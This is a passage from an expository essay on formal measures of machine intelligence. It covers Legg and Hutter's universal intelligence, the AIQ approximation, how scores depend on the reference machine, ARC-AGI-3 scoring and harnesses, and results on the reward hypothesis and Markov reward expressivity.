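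Legg and Hutter check the measure informally against a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every regularity. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low because it can only play chess, which takes a long program to describe and so has a small weight. A basic learner does better. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, picks the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This agent fails in the environment that rewards alternating actions because it doesn't take its own last action into account, but a learner whose table covers the last two cycles succeeds. If that learner also plans two rewards ahead, it will climb the playground slide. AIXI gets the highest possible score, as expected, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match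 AIXI's equations.

Extending the basic learner does not necessarily raise its score, although they infer that it does because the more general agent can adapt to anything the simpler one can. A table that covers two cycles has many more entries to fill, so the agent takes longer to learn simple patterns and loses reward in the meantime.

The measure doesn't depend on what happens inside an agent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether an agent works that way, as long as it can succeed in a huge range of environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that an agent could in principle get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by using a table to look up what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period,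 since discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition and left the construction of a test to later work. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built one and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. (It isn't a quotient. They chose the name because people recognise IQ as a measure of intelligence.)

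Legg and Veness avoid computing K by choosing environments at random. If a tester tosses a coin for each bit of a program until the program is complete, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Short programs come up more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards over the sample already weights the environments correctly. With random sampling, every program that computes an environment adds to its weight, but the shortest contributes most. The C-test of 1998, which involved filling in missing letters in sequences such as a, d, g, j, did measure complexity directly. Legg and Veness report that this took more than two trillion program runs for a program of 15 symbols.

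The programs are written in BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer by 1, read a number, write a number, and begin and end a loop. In the main tests, the numbers ran from 0 to 4, and raising 4 by 1 gave 0. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that produces a random number, so that environments can involve chance.

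In each cycle, the test places the agent's actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes becomes the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the second becomes the observation. If the program tries to write more, the cycle ends.

If the program `,.+.` takes the agent's latest action as input, the comma reads that action, the first full stop writes it as the reward, the plus sign adds 1, and the second full stop writes the result as the observation. The best policy is to choose action 4 every time. Only the order in which the program writes the two numbers distinguishes the goal from the dynamics.

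Some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. So Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit. They also remove pointless code, such as a plus sign followed by a minus sign, and discard programs that lack an instruction to read or an instruction to write.

The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of the program's rewards. With the sign reversed, the best action in the example is 0. If a random agent's expected score is 40 with one setting of the bit, it is -40 with the other, so the agent's AIQ is zero. Legg and Veness credit this zero baseline to José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe.

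They dropped the condition that rewards total at most 1 because they could not tell whether a random program would satisfy it. Geometric discounting was an alternative, but it gives the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has had the most time to learn. They settled on fixed-length trials in which every reward counts equally.

Legg and Veness ran the test on six agents:

- Random picks its actions at random.
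- Freq ignores observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward so far.
- Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) does the same but also credits each reward to actions further back.
- HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ) and adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the practical approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues.

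Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which was tested on fewer because it takes much more computation to run. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. In shorter trials the scores fell, since the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, though the other agents kept their order. Its complex model of the world seems to learn slowly, and Legg and Veness tried without success to modify the agent to score as well on short runs. Legg and Hutter's argument about larger tables leaves out this drawback of generality.

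Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI itself, in trials of 50,000 cycles. Its score rose consistently as it did more planning. Basing its predictions on more of the history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure, and longer trials might have changed the result.

They then tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, and a higher limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same. They also swapped the reward and the observation on the output tape, which changes the goal wherever the two numbers differ. In the example, action 4 would then earn the lowest reward and action 3 the highest. The results were again qualitatively the same, which is reassuring because the choice of which number to call the reward was arbitrary.

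The environments were less trivial than one might expect of random programs. In a sample of 200,000, a good share had 20 symbols or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but many programs of 30 symbols were incomprehensible to them. To use their computing time well, they sampled more heavily from the groups of programs whose results varied most and corrected for this in the average. When they tested HLQ(λ), this sampling reduced the share of programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

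The ranking is encouraging but limited evidence that the test works. Legg and Veness searched for the settings at which each agent scored best, so the scores are for agents tuned to the test. They judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected, and they concede that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) later tried to reproduce the results. Its scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents corresponded well with the originals, but its scores for MC-AIXI differed. The ranking of the simple agents is therefore more secure than the first place of MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent. *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) judged AIQ the most suitable practical candidate then available, but noted several known limitations.

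### Dependence on the reference machine

In the table for the two coin games, shortening one program by a couple of bits relative to the other reversed the order of the agents that don't learn. Bill Hibbard pointed out in 2009 that the measure depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Veness call this perhaps the most worrying potential problem with it. They compare reference machines to programming languages. On a machine resembling Lisp, which is built around lists, environments that involve lists have short programs and so count for more. A machine resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules, favours environments with a logical structure. They suggest that a very elaborate reference machine could imitate the real world, giving each challenge roughly its real-life probability, but it would be far harder to build.

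Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Legg and Veness also used a simple and natural machine, BF, and noted that it was the first and only one they tried.

Leike and Hutter show how bad an unsuitable choice of universal prior can be, mainly by mixing an existing prior with one chosen environment. Suppose we shrink all the weights in a universal prior to a thousandth of their original values and give the remaining 99.9 per cent to a single environment. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Suppose also that in the chosen environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under the new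 prior, AIXI built with the original prior scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A bad prior can also make an agent do badly, even if the measure stays the same. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that keeps to the policy never sees evidence that it is not in this environment. AIXI with such a prior departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. For example, if the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI will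 keep following the policy, although tossing a coin would do better. By the original measure, an AIXI with a badly chosen dogmatic prior can score close to the lowest possible.

In a third construction, the reference machine puts a string of m bits in front of each program and uses it to decide which of the agent's first m actions to flip, where each action is a 0 or a 1. Averaged over all possible strings, every action has the same consequences, so all policies get the same score if only the first m cycles count.

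Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the stationary distribution he needed does not exist. One could also require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. This requirement may not exclude much either, since by Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine with a dogmatic prior that tolerates rewards down to 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to contain the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is to do nothing.

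These theorems show that bad machines exist, which is compatible with Legg and Veness's finding that one ordinary machine gives sensible results for a few ordinary agents. But Legg and Hutter's claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria is wrong, since a score means little unless it comes with the name of the machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. A tester interested in chess could choose a machine on which environments related to chess have the shortest programs. This makes sense for a special-purpose test, but it means giving up a single scale.

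Alexander tries to compare agents without any weights. He treats environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a voting rule satisfying two reasonable conditions must make one voter a dictator, so intelligence would again depend on a single environment. With infinitely many voters, there are other rules based on free ultrafilters, which specify for every set of voters whether it is a winning bloc. Nobody can write down a concrete free ultrafilter, because the proofs that they exist don't construct any. Different ultrafilters can also rank agents differently, so the comparison still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of the voting rule instead of the reference machine.

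### Agents that ignore reward

The measure also assumes that agents pursue reward. Alexander and Hutter work out what happens when an agent doesn't. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent has one too, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. A mirror-image agent in a mirror-image environment earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment.

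Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. One way to make a machine symmetric is to require every program to begin with a keyword that sets the sign of the rewards, much as the first bit does in AIQ. On a symmetric machine, the scores of an agent and its mirror image add up to zero. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score is zero.

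The coin game shows the cancellation. This table gives average rewards per round with fair coins, again ignoring the rounds spent on learning:

| Agent | Right guess +1, wrong guess −1 | Mirror image of the game | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Always guesses 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns to gain reward | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Learns to avoid reward | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

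An agent might perfectly follow the instructions in its observations but ignore the reward. It would do well in environments where obedience earns reward and equally badly in their mirror images, where obedience earns punishment. On a symmetric machine it would score zero, the same as an agent that acts at random.

An agent that consistently avoids reward gets a negative score, which Alexander and Hutter think is right for a measure of performance. But it must be as skilled as an agent that seeks reward. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns one kind of agent into the other. Alexander and Hutter compare the reward-avoiding agent to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, and so evidently knows the answers. They offer the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure of how consistently an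 agent can push its reward to either extreme. The agent that avoids reward then gets a positive score, but the obedient agent still gets zero.

### Balanced environments, human players and chosen goals

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that uses only what they call balanced environments, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected average reward is zero. This differs from AIQ, where a random agent's gains in one program cancel its losses in another. They also require that the agent's actions can always still affect its reward, which rules out an environment like HeavenHell, where the first action determines all later rewards. They designed the test for people, animals and machines of any speed, and called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

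Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified test of this kind on people in 2011. As Legg and Veness describe it, each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved from state to state along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a file-compression program. People did no better than simple Q-learning.

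This was awkward for a project that aimed to develop formal intelligence tests for a wide range of subjects (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*). Few people would conclude that a table of running averages is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the choice of environments explains the result, because algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. Legg and Hutter had already questioned in 2007 whether humans would score very high on universal intelligence, because much of the brain is specialised for signals from human sense organs. If this specialisation does lower human scores, the result would be accurate but would mostly show how far this scale is from the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

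One response is to choose environments and goals that resemble the ones people actually face. Ben Goertzel proposed a measure in 2010, which he called pragmatic general intelligence, that makes this choice explicit. It has one set of weights for environments and another for the goals within each environment. Leaving out a further sum over periods of time, the score is

Σ ν(μ) × w(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

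where ν(μ) is the weight of the environment μ, w(g, μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment, and V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent π achieves it. In the coin example, a tester could decide that paying for right guesses should count nine times as much as paying for wrong ones, whatever the lengths of the programs. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent that always guesses 1 scores 0.50, the agent that always guesses 0 scores 0.30, and the learner scores 0.525.

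An advantage of Goertzel's measure is that anyone can see and dispute the weights, which in Υ are hidden in the choice of reference machine. But someone has to choose them, and they affect how general an agent must be to score well. In the example, the learner scores only 0.025 higher than the better of the two fixed agents, because the tester gives one goal so much weight that an agent built for that goal does almost as well.

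## Tests in which the agent must work out the goal

In AIQ's environments, the agent receives a reward after every action, so it can always tell whether one action brought a higher reward than another. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, gives the agent much less information. It is a collection of small video games, and nobody tells the player how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists setting a goal without instructions among the abilities that the test should measure, along with exploring, modelling the environment and planning.

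The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They assume only knowledge that the designers consider basic to everyone: objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The Foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps another 110 private for testing.

### One game, step by step

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system built to play such games and gives the full rules of one public game, ft09, as an example.

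At each turn, the player sees a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. In ft09, the frame shows answer squares next to goal squares, and a legend with an ordered list of colours. Clicking an answer square changes it to the next colour in the legend and, in later levels, may also change nearby squares. The position of the coloured parts in each goal square shows which colours the answer squares around it should have. The level ends when all the answer squares match.

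The player starts out knowing none of this. The only action is to click on one of 4,096 cells. Other games use up to five keys, sometimes with an undo button. Nothing moves until the player acts, though one action can set off an animation of several frames.

When the player completes a level, the next one begins. The player can lose some games, such as ls20, whose first level gives the player three lives. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gives his agent a status file with each frame, showing its progress through the levels and whether the game has reached the state WIN or GAME_OVER. After GAME_OVER, the agent can reset the level and try again, but its earlier actions on that level still count.

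To score an agent, the Foundation compares it with people who are playing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the Foundation ranks those who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle player as the baseline (the third of four or five). If the baseline is h actions and the agent took a actions, the agent's score for the level is

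min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning does not lower the score. The Foundation describes the maximum for a level as 115 per cent, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives about 132 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

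The Foundation says that humans can solve all the games. It accepted a game if at least two of the ten people completed every level, and for many games six or more did.

### Completion as a reward

A sign of completion has the form of a reward. We can count it as 1 when the player completes a level and 0 the rest of the time. Courtis and colleagues do this for ft09:

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if every answer square has its target colour in s′, and 0 otherwise

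Here s is the state before the click, a is the click and s′ is the state after it.

A reward channel also needs an agent that pursues the reward, and language models were not built to maximise the number of levels they complete in ft09. The Foundation therefore states this aim in its prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In Legg and Hutter's terms, the tester explains the narrow goal, to win, and the game determines the broad goal, which is whatever counts as winning.

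The signal leaves out part of what the tester cares about. The agent never receives the squared ratio, and the Foundation's prompt doesn't mention that the number of actions matters. An agent whose only goal was to complete levels would have no reason to prefer 10 clicks to 40, unless it discounted later rewards.

The larger difficulty is that the signal rarely changes. Suppose a level of ft09 has eight answer squares and two colours, and each click changes only the square it hits. If the game showed after every click how many squares were right, a player could click each square once and click it again whenever the number fell. That would take at most 15 clicks. With a baseline of 10 clicks, the player would score at least 44 per cent without ever having to notice the goal squares.

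There are 256 possible colourings, and one of them ends the level. If the game reports only completion, a player who tries them one after another, changing one square at a time, needs 128 clicks on average. The Foundation would stop this player after 50 clicks, with about a one in five chance of having finished. A player who understands the goal squares needs at most eight clicks, because the level is like Hutter's combination lock except that it shows the combination.

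Until the first completion, the player has to guess the goal. Suppose a player considers two possible goals, matching the goal squares or making all the answer squares the same colour. Until one of these arrangements comes up, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0 after every click, so the zeros don't change the odds between them. To learn anything about the goal, the player must produce one of the arrangements and see what happens, and which one to try first depends on what seemed plausible from the start. Courtis and colleagues call this "goal-directed falsification". A plan that reaches the supposed goal either earns the reward or shows that something in the player's model is wrong. If the clicks have unexpected effects along the way, the mistake may be about how clicks work and not about the goal.

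The designers reduce the problem by making the first level an easy tutorial, so the first completion comes early. In ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. The Foundation's limit for levels in general is one in 10,000. Even completing a level can leave the goal unclear. If the goal squares in the first level all required red, completing it would fit both hypotheses, and the player would need a later level to find out which was right.

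An agent can also search for a way to win without first guessing the goal. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the frame, and tried many combinations of actions to find one that won. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games.

### How people guess

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public games. They told participants that each game's goal was unknown and asked them to try to win. The dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people. A language model did most of the annotation, and the researchers checked samples of it.

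In the game TU93, one player decided before the 14th action that a green spot was the goal, and reached it only after the 23rd. The player had guessed correctly from the look of the scene, without any reward to indicate the goal. In BP35, another player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea after testing it. A player of CN04 could see that some red endpoints had to meet, but not how. They tried various ways of fitting the shapes together, and reported understanding the goal only after completing the level and getting the reward.

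Liu and colleagues count 57 occasions on which players did not know the goal of a level. On 36 of these, the players had at least one candidate. In 119 completed games, language-model agents did not know the goal on 83 occasions, and they had candidates on 79 of these. One agent, unsure of the goal in the game AR25, considered aligning a shape with a target and fitting it into a template.

The agents also used analogies with familiar games. One interpreted ft09 in terms of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. The analogy is useful for the later levels of ft09, where a click can change several squares, but it is misleading about the goal. In Lights Out the player has to turn every light off, so an agent that borrowed this aim would start by making all the squares the same colour.

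The human data include only completed games, so they show how successful players worked out the goal but exclude people who held on to a wrong guess until they gave up.

### What the surrounding software gives back

A language model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the frames, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can also give the model part of the goal. In his task description, Rodionov tells his agent to reach WIN without a GAME_OVER and without wasting actions. He adds that later levels usually extend earlier ones, that an animation usually means something important has happened, and that the first four actions usually mean up, down, left and right.

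With this description, the agent no longer has to work out that the game can be won, which status to aim for, or that it should limit its actions. It still has to discover which arrangement produces WIN and what its actions do. In ft09, this includes working out what the goal squares mean.

Rodionov kept the description the same and varied the rest of the harness. The baseline agent has an instruction to continue until it has completed the task. A second version has an instruction to stop and report when it is unsure, after which a script reminds it of the goal and tells it to carry on, without giving any advice. In a third version the script also resets the game after each loss. The fourth is an older agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, which sorts its records by level and attempt and has to keep a written account of how the game works. These are the average scores on the 25 public games, in per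 cent:

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted resets | Designed for ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

None of the harnesses adds rules or solutions for a particular game, yet the scores in the first row nearly double from left to right. The versions with higher scores also used more computation, and Rodionov can't separate the benefit of better procedures from that of more thinking. Since every agent received the same objective, the experiment doesn't measure how much stating it helps.

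Knowing the goal doesn't guarantee success. Rodionov also tested the first two versions on AGI Maze, whose description states the full goal, which is to find the treasure and leave the maze. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored between 69 and 72 per cent on single mazes, though on a different scale.

A harness can also provide a method for finding the goal. OPINE-World has its model keep a written record of candidate goals, turns the leading candidate into a yes-or-no test that a program can apply to each state, and searches for actions that lead to a state that passes. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. Without the component that directs exploration towards poorly understood objects, the score was 58.2 per cent. It fell most in games where this version failed to discover a mechanic it needed to make progress, such as a button. Much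 of the gain therefore came from learning how the games work rather than from guessing what they reward.

Some harnesses contain strategies that fit only certain games. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without it. The Foundation therefore excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 from its official leaderboard.

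### Scores and what they mix together

Official scores rose very fast in 2026. The best model at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent after a revision in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, a result that The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

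| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March (revised in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

These are no longer the newest models, since thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

The scores at release were low even for the tutorial levels. An agent that completed only the first level of a five-level game, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, would score 1.7 per cent. The best model's average score was less than a third of that.

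A score of 99.9 per cent is strong evidence that Astra can discover what counts as winning in unfamiliar games of this kind, because the private games are hard to win by chance and an agent that wandered until it succeeded would lose most of its score for inefficiency. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. He must mean the runs with the adapter, because otherwise the overall score would be far above 62.7 per cent.

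It is less clear how much Astra's guesses depend on its training, which may have included many similar puzzles. The Foundation found a sign of this in an earlier ARC test, where Google's Gemini 3 used the test's code for translating numbers into colours even though the prompt didn't contain it. For this reason, the designers try to make the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

A middling score is weak evidence of whether the agent understood the goal. Astra's two results come from the same model, and the adapter gives it no information about the games, only more of its own earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues count 12 of the 25 public games completed with the Standard harness and all 25 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's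 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material.

Much of the shortfall with the Standard harness was therefore a memory problem. But memory is also part of working out a goal, because an agent that forgets which arrangements it has tried can't rule out the goals those arrangements would have achieved.

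Planning also affects the score, because the actions a player takes after understanding the mechanisms still count against them. Liu and colleagues looked at levels where players had shown that they understood every main mechanism. After that, people took another 95 actions on average to finish, and language-model agents with harnesses took another 49. These averages are rough, because only 228 of the 1,057 levels that people completed had enough evidence for this comparison.

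A tester could isolate goal inference by telling some copies of an agent the winning condition and leaving the others to find it. For ft09, this would take one extra sentence in Rodionov's description, saying that every answer square must match its goal squares. If the informed copies scored much higher, the others had been losing points because they didn't know the goal. If they scored about the same, the agent's failures would come from problems with exploration, memory or planning.

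## Which goals a reward signal can express

The goal of completing levels in ft09 is easy to express as a reward signal. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal can be expressed this way. On his view, we can understand having any goal or purpose as trying to make total reward as large as possible on average, where each reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, that the agent receives.

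Reinforcement learning researchers call this claim the reward hypothesis and have mostly treated it as a background assumption. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which properties a goal must have for the hypothesis to be true of it, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself.

### Preferences that a number can represent

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a ranking of histories. These histories contain observations and actions but no rewards, because the researchers hope to derive reward from the ranking. Since chance affects what happens, the ranking must also cover lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The ranking does not depend on any particular environment; the environment and the policy only determine which lottery the agent faces. One policy is at least as good as another if its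 lottery ranks at least as high at every sufficiently late cut-off point.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had worked out in the 1940s when numbers can represent such a ranking. It has to satisfy four axioms, for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
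- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u gives each history a number so that the better lottery always has the higher expected u. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

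The utility function u becomes a reward if the agent receives, after each step, the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history. These rewards add up to the final utility, apart from a constant. So Sutton's hypothesis is true if the four axioms hold and reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues call this case trivial.

The axioms are open to dispute. Transitivity is the hardest to give up, since circular preferences give an agent nothing definite to aim for. Completeness is more doubtful. It allows indifference, such as liking apples and bananas equally, but rules out having no view on whether justice matters more than mercy. A designer who has no such view must still choose numbers, and the agent will treat them as an exact rate of exchange.

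Independence and continuity both fail when a goal includes a strict limit. Suppose a delivery robot may use at most 10 units of charge per trip on average, and should make as many deliveries as it can within that limit. Route A makes 4 deliveries for 10 units, route B makes 6 for 12, and route C makes 2 for 8. Route B is over the limit, so A is better than B. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and takes route C on tails. It averages 3 deliveries for 9 units if it takes A on heads, and 4 deliveries for 10 units if it takes B. Both averages are within the limit, so B is now better than A, a reversal that independence rules out.

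The same routes violate continuity. A is better than C, and C is better than B, so under continuity some mixture of A and B would be exactly as good as C. But A on its own is better than C, and any chance of taking B puts the robot over the limit, which makes the mixture worse than C.

Replacing the limit with a penalty for each unit of charge does not work here. If the penalty is smaller than the reward for one delivery, B is the best route. If it is larger, C is best, and if the two are equal, all three routes tie. Adding a bonus for taking route A would make the rewards rank the coin tosses wrongly. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that problems with such limits do not always fit their notion of a goal. A designer who wants the limit could equally conclude that this notion is too narrow.

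Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people often violate the axioms when they choose. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from how people pursue it, so someone who pursues a goal badly may still have a well-ordered one. This reply protects the theorem, but it assumes that people's goals have a rational expression, which is much of what a sceptic would deny.

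A separate dispute concerns what the pursuit of reward can produce. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour with most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. They contrast this with the idea that perception, language and social intelligence each come from a goal designed to elicit that ability. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov objects that reward maximisation does not explain many of these abilities, including knowledge, language and imitation. Another 2022 reply was titled *Scalar reward is not enough*, and researchers who study what reward can express also examine the restriction to one number. Bowling and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Miura that state-based rewards with several components can express strictly more than those with one, but they add that this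 extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. These results don't settle the 2021 claim, because even if a reward expressed a goal perfectly, an agent could pursue it without ever learning a language. The reward hypothesis itself remains contested. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count it among three dogmas that have shaped their field.

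### Rewards that depend only on the current state

The textbook setting uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a Markov reward. In one version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies. The reward captures the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower one.

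They prove that some sets have no such reward. Their main example has two states and two actions. Imagine two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and an agent that moves to the other room after every press. Alice wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Let the rewards in the first room be a for left and b for right, and in the second room c for left and d for right. One visit to each room then earns the following:

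| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | right | yes | a + d |
| right | left | yes | b + c |
| left | left | no | a + c |
| right | right | no | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. If she makes the acceptable policies equally good and the best available, the unacceptable ones must be just as good. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies the rewards in the second room by a common factor.

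Another such task is to keep moving in one direction on a grid, with any direction allowed, when the state consists only of the agent's coordinates. Abel and colleagues also give an example in which Alice wants Bob to take a particular action in a state he never reaches. No reward can distinguish policies that differ only in that state, but this is less troubling because those policies produce identical histories.

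Abel and colleagues also found these failures in random sets of acceptable policies. They drew 200 sets for each condition, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. The share with one fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another, as the example of the rooms would suggest.

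Alice can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues to find out in advance whether a suitable reward exists for her task. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. It calculates how often each policy visits each state, writes the comparisons as linear inequalities, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of its input. But Alice has to know the environment. For some tasks, no single reward works in all of several environments, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. This matters less to a tester in Legg and Hutter's framework, who writes a new reward rule for each environment, than to a designer who must fix one rule before knowing where the agent will operate.

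Bowling and colleagues identify the axiom that the task with the two rooms violates. It is a fifth one, which they add to the usual four and call temporal γ-indifference. Write x·A for the future in which step x comes first and A follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for any step x and any futures A and B, where γ(x) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. In the example, pressing right in the second room is better after left in the first and worse after right, so the order does reverse.

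Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ represent it, with

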